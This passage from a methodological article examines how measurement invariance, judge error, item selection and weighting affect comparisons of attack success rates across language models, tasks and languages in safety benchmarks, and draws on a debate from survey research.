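Bulut's analysis of coding agents divides the variation in ability among the language model, the scaffold around it, and the particular combination of the two. Across all 166 agents, the language model accounted for 53% of the variation and the scaffold for 38%. But 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, so for many agents the division depended mostly on the statistical assumptions. Among 35 agents whose models and scaffolds overlapped more, the shares were 81% and 14%.

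Even those figures are imprecise, as the 95% interval for the language model's share runs from 54% to 93%. A safety study would have the same trouble with developers that contribute only one model, because it could not use the responses to separate the model's effect from the developer's. Comparisons of languages or task framings are easier, because every model can answer in every condition.

Held-out prediction is a useful check if the held-out data are different enough from the rest. Stewart and colleagues held out individual responses, so the training data still contained the same model's responses to other items and its relatives' responses to the same item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a random quarter of the models when they tested shorter benchmarks, but relatives of those models could remain in the other three quarters. Holding out all of a developer's models is a stricter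 test. In the multilingual study, including prompt-specific language gaps improved AUC about half as much for a held-out developer as for randomly held-out responses.

Good predictions don't prove that a statistical model has divided the variation correctly. For 36 agents that combined a familiar language model and scaffold in a new way, Bulut's mixed model was off by an average of 7.4 percentage points when predicting the success rate. Averaging the same language model's other results was about as accurate, with an average error of 7.2 points.

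## How unequal measurement distorts comparisons, and when it does not matter

A failure of invariance distorts some comparisons more than others. Suppose one model has a higher attack success rate (ASR) in translation than in summarization. The gap reflects both how severe each task is as a test and how this model behaves in it, and the two percentages are not enough to separate these effects.

In Chu and colleagues' comparison of tasks, Qwen3's rates of harmful output in translation and summarization differed by 22 percentage points. The averages they report imply that the other eight models' rates were about 45.7% in translation and 35.8% in summarization, a gap of about 10 points. Translation therefore seems to be the more severe test for models in general, but its severity probably doesn't explain all of Qwen3's gap, which is about twice the average for the others.

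Someone deciding where to put an output filter for Qwen3 can ignore unequal measurement, because the model's translations contain harmful text more often, whatever the cause. Unequal measurement is a problem only if someone wants to conclude that Qwen3 is less careful when it translates.

A weaker loading is harder to notice when only one model is tested. In the earlier invented example, it raised the safer model's ASR in summarization and lowered the less safe model's. A tester with only one of those models would mistake the change in ASR for a difference in severity.

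### One model in two languages

Comparisons between languages also include errors from translation and judging, and one can be much larger than the other. The average differential item functioning (DIF) and discrimination in Zhang and colleagues' multilingual study imply that poorly translated prompts were about 1.2 logits harder for models to answer safely than well-translated ones. If the well-translated prompts have an ASR of 10%, the poorly translated ones would have an ASR of about 27%. But only 4% of the prompts are poorly translated, so they would raise the overall ASR by 0.7 percentage points.

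When 10% of responses are truly unsafe, each extra percentage point in the judge's false positive rate adds 0.9 points to the measured attack success rate, while each point lost from its true positive rate removes only 0.1. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in English and 8% in Swahili would make a model that is equally safe in both languages look 5.4 points worse in Swahili. For models that rarely respond unsafely, checking the judge's false positives in each language may make the comparison more accurate than improving the translations would.

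Comparing two models within Swahili is easier, because anything that makes the prompts harder for both models by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The comparison still requires prompts and a judge that are not biased toward either model.

### Several models on an average

Averages over several formats raise a further problem, which an invented example shows. Models A and B have these ASRs:

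| Model | Chat | Translation | Summarization | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 30% | 40% |

If all four formats measured one trait with positive loadings, the safer model would have the lower expected ASR in every format. Here, model A has the lower expected ASR in chat and translation, and model B has the lower one in summarization and classification. Only the classification difference would clearly exceed chance with 100 independent prompts per format, but all four differences would with 1,000.

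The two models have different averages depending on how one takes them.

| Method | A | B | Lower ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all four formats | 30.0% | 23.75% | B |
| Without classification | 16.7% | 18.3% | A |
| 70% chat, 10% for each other format | 15.0% | 15.5% | A |
| Refusing to classify counts as the error | 20.0% | 28.75% | A |
| Average of the logits, converted back | 22.6% | 21.5% | B |

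B's lead depends almost entirely on classification. If the other three formats share the remaining weight equally, A has the lower average whenever classification makes up less than about 5% of the total weight. The scoring rule matters just as much. A moderator who needs harmful texts labeled would count a refusal to classify as a failure, so A's failure rate on classification would fall from 70% to 30% and B's would rise from 40% to 60%.

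B comes out ahead because the change from chat to classification affects the two models unequally. The log-odds of an unsafe response rise by 3.8 for A and 1.8 for B. If A's had also risen by 1.8, its ASR would be 24% in classification and 18.5% on average, well below B's average. Because the increases differ, no common correction for classification can make the scores comparable. Gringras found uneven changes in practice, when one scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 look worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 look better.

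A shift that affects both models equally can still change an average, because it changes how many percentage points a given difference in logits corresponds to. A format with ASRs near 50% therefore has more influence on an equally weighted average than one with ASRs near zero. A weaker loading reduces a format's influence by bringing the models' scores closer together.

### Near-tied models and the choice of items

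Without classification, A leads B by 1.7 points. Zheng and Yang tested whether such narrow leads remain when a benchmark keeps only the items with little DIF between model families. Their five benchmarks measure capability, not safety, and have between 1,267 and 14,042 items each.

They kept the 50% of items with the least DIF and weighted them so that each subject and difficulty level counted as much as it had in the full set. They chose the items using models from one half of the organizations, scored models from the other half, and then swapped the halves.

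Any shorter test will reorder some closely scored pairs of models by chance, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length and the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped ranks when their original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Low-DIF items | Random items (median) | Difference |
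|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 points |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

When two models were nearly tied on MMLU-Pro, their original order predicted their order on the low-DIF items hardly better than chance. But the overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switching order, so DIF between families matters mainly for close comparisons.

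Differences between families explain only part of the effect. In the four benchmarks with an effect, near-tied models from the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often than with random items. The additional effect for models from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points. A more conventional adjustment for ability reduced the total effect to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. No family did consistently better on the low-DIF items across benchmarks.

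A change in ranking doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong. Zheng and Yang say that the low-DIF items do not measure the construct better, and they looked for topics that might explain the DIF and found none. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a lead of less than one point needs evidence that it doesn't depend on the choice of items.

Safety benchmarks probably need at least as much caution because many are smaller. One percentage point on HarmBench is four prompts.

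### Short tests chosen by item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) can also shorten a benchmark by selecting the items that best separate the models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, using six safety benchmarks with results for 29 to 82 models. After each item, their adaptive method updates the estimate of the model's trait and chooses the next item to be the most informative at that level. They also built fixed short tests that every model takes.

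In each trial, they set aside ten models at random and estimated the item parameters from the rest. They then compared the ten models' ranking on the short test with their ranking by average score on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations for the adaptive method and for the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Full length | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
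| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Going from 5,694 items to six is a remarkable reduction, but a correlation of 0.9 still allows many ranking errors. If ten models are ranked and each neighboring pair (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) is swapped, the rank correlation is still 0.94. These short tests can rank models roughly, but they can't determine the order of models that are nearly tied.

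The adaptive method did worse than random selection on SafetyBench, perhaps because only 19 models were available to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items. On AIR-Bench, its advantage over random selection had almost disappeared by 38 items.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models even on a benchmark that nearly all of them pass. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models score above 95%, yet their trait estimates range from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the change from percentages to a logit scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are only 4.2 points apart, but their logits differ by 3.8. The logit scale makes such differences easier to see but adds no information about the models.

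The larger risk is using a short test in a new setting. All the results above are for English prompts and for models drawn from the same pool as those used to estimate the parameters. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on that set of models and are not fixed properties of the items. The estimates may also fail to carry over between languages. Dhar and colleagues found that the discriminations of mathematics questions in two languages correlated at only 0.10, so the six most informative safety prompts in English may be no more informative than any other six in Thai.

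Short tests also give each item's DIF more weight. Suppose a translation shifts every item by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The resulting error is typically about 0.01 logits when averaged over 5,694 equally weighted items, but 0.4 logits over six items, which is enough to move an ASR near 50% by 10 percentage points. A developer who wants to use a short test in another language should first run the full benchmark in that language on a varied set of models.

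### What developers and leaderboards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports safety test results in separate sections for single harmful requests, longer conversations, child safety, mental health, bias, malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, and hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Its summary describes the results as mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

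This kind of profile avoids the problem with models A and B because readers can see where a model got worse. Languages get less attention. The contents list puts multilingual performance under capabilities, with two tests of knowledge and understanding, and has no heading for safety by language.

A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a risk threshold on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. The card also states whether each test used Mythos or Fable, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. The standard safety tests used Mythos, so their failure rates are not those that Fable users would experience.

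Even a verbal summary can hide an average. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's overall safety performance as comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. That judgement depends on how much weight each result was given, which the summary does not show. Anthropic had also updated its tests of longer conversations, so a fair comparison requires running both models on the new tests.

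Leaderboards more often use explicit averages. According to Spagliardi and colleagues, safety benchmarks generally give every item to every model and take a simple average, and projects such as HELM Safety and TrustLLM combine several benchmarks into one leaderboard. A simple average also weights each topic by how many prompts the benchmark's makers wrote about it. For example, a quarter of HarmBench's prompts are about copyright, so copyright requests make up a quarter of its score.

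Giving whole benchmarks equal weight in an average doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking either. Stewart and colleagues considered four HELM Safety datasets, and all but HarmBench are saturated. HarmBench would probably decide most of the order in an equal average of the four, because the models differ much less on the other three.

### Whether a fair comparison needs invariance

The argument that a fair comparison needs invariance has four premises:

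1. People who compare two ASRs want to draw a conclusion about how safe the models are.
2. Safety is a trait, and a model's responses reflect it.
3. A difference in scores supports a conclusion about the trait only if equal levels of the trait would give equal expected scores.
4. Without invariance, equal levels of the trait can give different expected scores.

It follows that a difference in ASR does not support a conclusion about safety unless invariance holds.

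The first premise describes most comparisons, but not all. Chouldechova and colleagues call a statement like "The judge flagged 40% of these replies and 65% of those" descriptive. It does not require measurement invariance, but few people who publish such figures want to claim only that.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Someone can define the ASR as an average over a stated mix of uses, with no trait behind it:

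expected failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each w is the share of requests of one kind, and each p is the chance that the model responds unsafely to a request of that kind. If 70% of users' requests are chat and 10% belong to each of the other three formats, model A will fail on 15.0% of requests and model B on 15.5%. These rates hold even if the four formats have nothing in common. Chouldechova and colleagues' definition of an attack's success probability likewise averages over a stated population of goals and doesn't refer to a trait.

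This defense is sound, but it requires justifying the weights, the severity of harm and the scoring. The weights should come from evidence about use, and few benchmarks draw their prompts at random from what users ask. Weights based on use also don't describe an attacker, who can choose the format that works best. If classification labels are useless to the attacker, the relevant ASRs are those for summarization, 35% for A and 30% for B. B is then safer against the attacker, although A fails less often under the stated mix.

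The comparison also depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose an unsafe answer in chat does as much harm as two unsafe translations, five unsafe summaries or 100 unsafe classification labels. If the four formats are used equally, A causes the equivalent of 4.4 unsafe chat answers per 100 requests and B causes 6.0, which reverses their order in the simple average. People would choose different equivalences, but leaving them out means assuming that every failure does equal harm.

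The scoring problem remains even when the score is defined as an average. The formula uses the probability that a response is actually unsafe, but a tester sees only what a judge flags. If the judge makes more mistakes in one language or with one model, the average is wrong, even if it isn't meant to measure an underlying trait. Items no longer need to behave alike, but the judge must still be accurate in every condition, or testers must know its errors and correct for them.

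The third premise is stricter than practice requires. A difference can support a conclusion if it is much larger than any plausible distortion. On the American prompts in *XL-SafetyBench*, the ASRs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick differed by about 8 logits. No known DIF on a typical prompt is nearly that large. But when two models are one or two points apart, a small distortion could reverse their ranking. An analyst who can't establish invariance can at least report how large the distortion would have to be to change the conclusion.

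The fourth premise follows from the definition of invariance. But the usual tests can miss a shift that all items share, so passing them is not enough to justify a comparison. Many analysts also never test for the equal residual variances that raw ASRs require, as Tse and colleagues showed.

### The dispute in survey research

Researchers who compare countries have argued about the same premises. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues that failures of invariance are often an arithmetic artifact. When a country's average is close to the lowest or highest possible answer on a survey question, people's answers have little room to vary. This changes the relationships between questions even if people understand the questions in the same way. The paper also finds that such failures do not affect how well a country's score relates to other variables.

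The pass rates of two pass-or-fail items limit how strongly the items can correlate. Items with pass rates of 50% and 60% can correlate at up to 0.82, but items with pass rates of 90% and 99% can correlate at no more than 0.30. A linear factor model could therefore produce different loadings for chat and summarization just because language models almost always pass in one of them.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered answers already deal with this problem. For safety benchmarks, the equivalents are the threshold and IRT models described earlier. They seem to be right about items with some failures in every condition. For saturated items, these models use the correct scale but have too little data to estimate the loadings well.

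The two groups also disagree about what a score represents. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues treat values as *formative*, meaning that the items together define the construct, without enough theoretical justification. In a *reflective* measure, the construct causes the answers, so the items should correlate. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) illustrates a formative measure with alcohol consumption. Adding up units of beer, wine and spirits gives a sensible total even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine.

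An expected failure rate is formative in this sense. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, points out that the conventional methods cannot test whether a formative measure is any good, because its items need not correlate. He suggests that a measure of democracy can rely instead on the definition that most political scientists accept. Safety researchers don't have an equally settled definition. For example, they disagree about whether a model should translate harmful text.

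Welzel and colleagues would instead check whether a score predicts the outcomes it should in theory. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes the scores are comparable, and give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort conclusions. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023) takes a middle position, agreeing that a narrow use of factor analysis can mislead but presenting simulations and survey data in which systematic bias also affects the expected relationships. A safety benchmark could have this problem if the same judge scored both the benchmark and the real incidents it is supposed to predict.

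In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintain that the artifact is mathematically proven and that invariance tests should carry less weight when groups have very different averages.

Bratt tested how much the choice matters in practice, using data on trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. The data did not meet the usual criteria for equal intercepts. He compared each country's simple average with its score from alignment, the method that allows for some unequal parameters. Across countries, the two scores correlated at 0.994 to 0.999 for trust in other people and at 0.983 to 0.998 for trust in political institutions.

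These correlations are less impressive than they look, because both scores come from the same three questions. Even a single question correlated at 0.96 or more with the alignment score. The two methods disagreed more when Bratt followed one country over time, with correlations for political trust of 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium. This is probably because trust varies less within a country over time than between countries, so a distortion of the same size matters more. Zheng and Yang's near-tied models show the same pattern.

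Simple averages also made the results look more certain than they were. In the latest survey round, the confidence intervals for political trust overlapped in 5.5% of comparisons between countries when Bratt used simple averages, and in 10.1% when he used alignment.

Bratt's most relevant result for safety benchmarks is that an invariance test missed the effect of a change in format. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, when the interviewers returned. There was no such fall in countries that had kept their interviewers. Yet the test found a smaller share of the social trust items' parameters to be unequal in the pandemic round (6.9%) than in the round before (7.6%) or the round after (11.4%).

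The new format apparently lowered the answers to all the questions together, which appears in the factor model as a real fall in trust. A switch from chat to summarization could distort safety scores in the same way. Bratt found the problem by comparing the results of countries that changed format with their own earlier results and with those of countries that did not change. Benchmark makers can make a better comparison by testing every model in both formats.

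### Reporting practices for each position

Treating an ASR as a sign of a trait and treating it as a defined average lead to different choices.

| Choice | Sign of a trait | Defined average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those that separate models and behave alike in every condition | A sample of the stated uses |
| An item with DIF | Remove it, or give it separate parameters | Keep it if users make such requests |
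| Weights | Estimated from the responses | Taken from frequency of use and severity of harm |
| A shorter test | The most informative items | A random sample within each kind of use |
| Evidence to publish | Item-level responses, anchor items and tests of invariance | The mix of uses, its source, and results under other weights |

A mistranslated prompt fits neither category, because it works differently from the original and is not a request the benchmark's makers meant to sample.

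Both positions support publishing the ASR for each task and language, the judge's error rates in each, and how the benchmark counts refusals and unusable answers. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own to the separate rates.

An analyst who wants to measure a trait should not publish an overall ranking of models A and B, because their order differs between formats. The analyst could still rank them within chat or within classification. An analyst who reports a defined average can publish 30.0% and 23.75% if the four formats are equally common and equally harmful. The report should then add that A ranks ahead of B if classification makes up less than about 5% of use.
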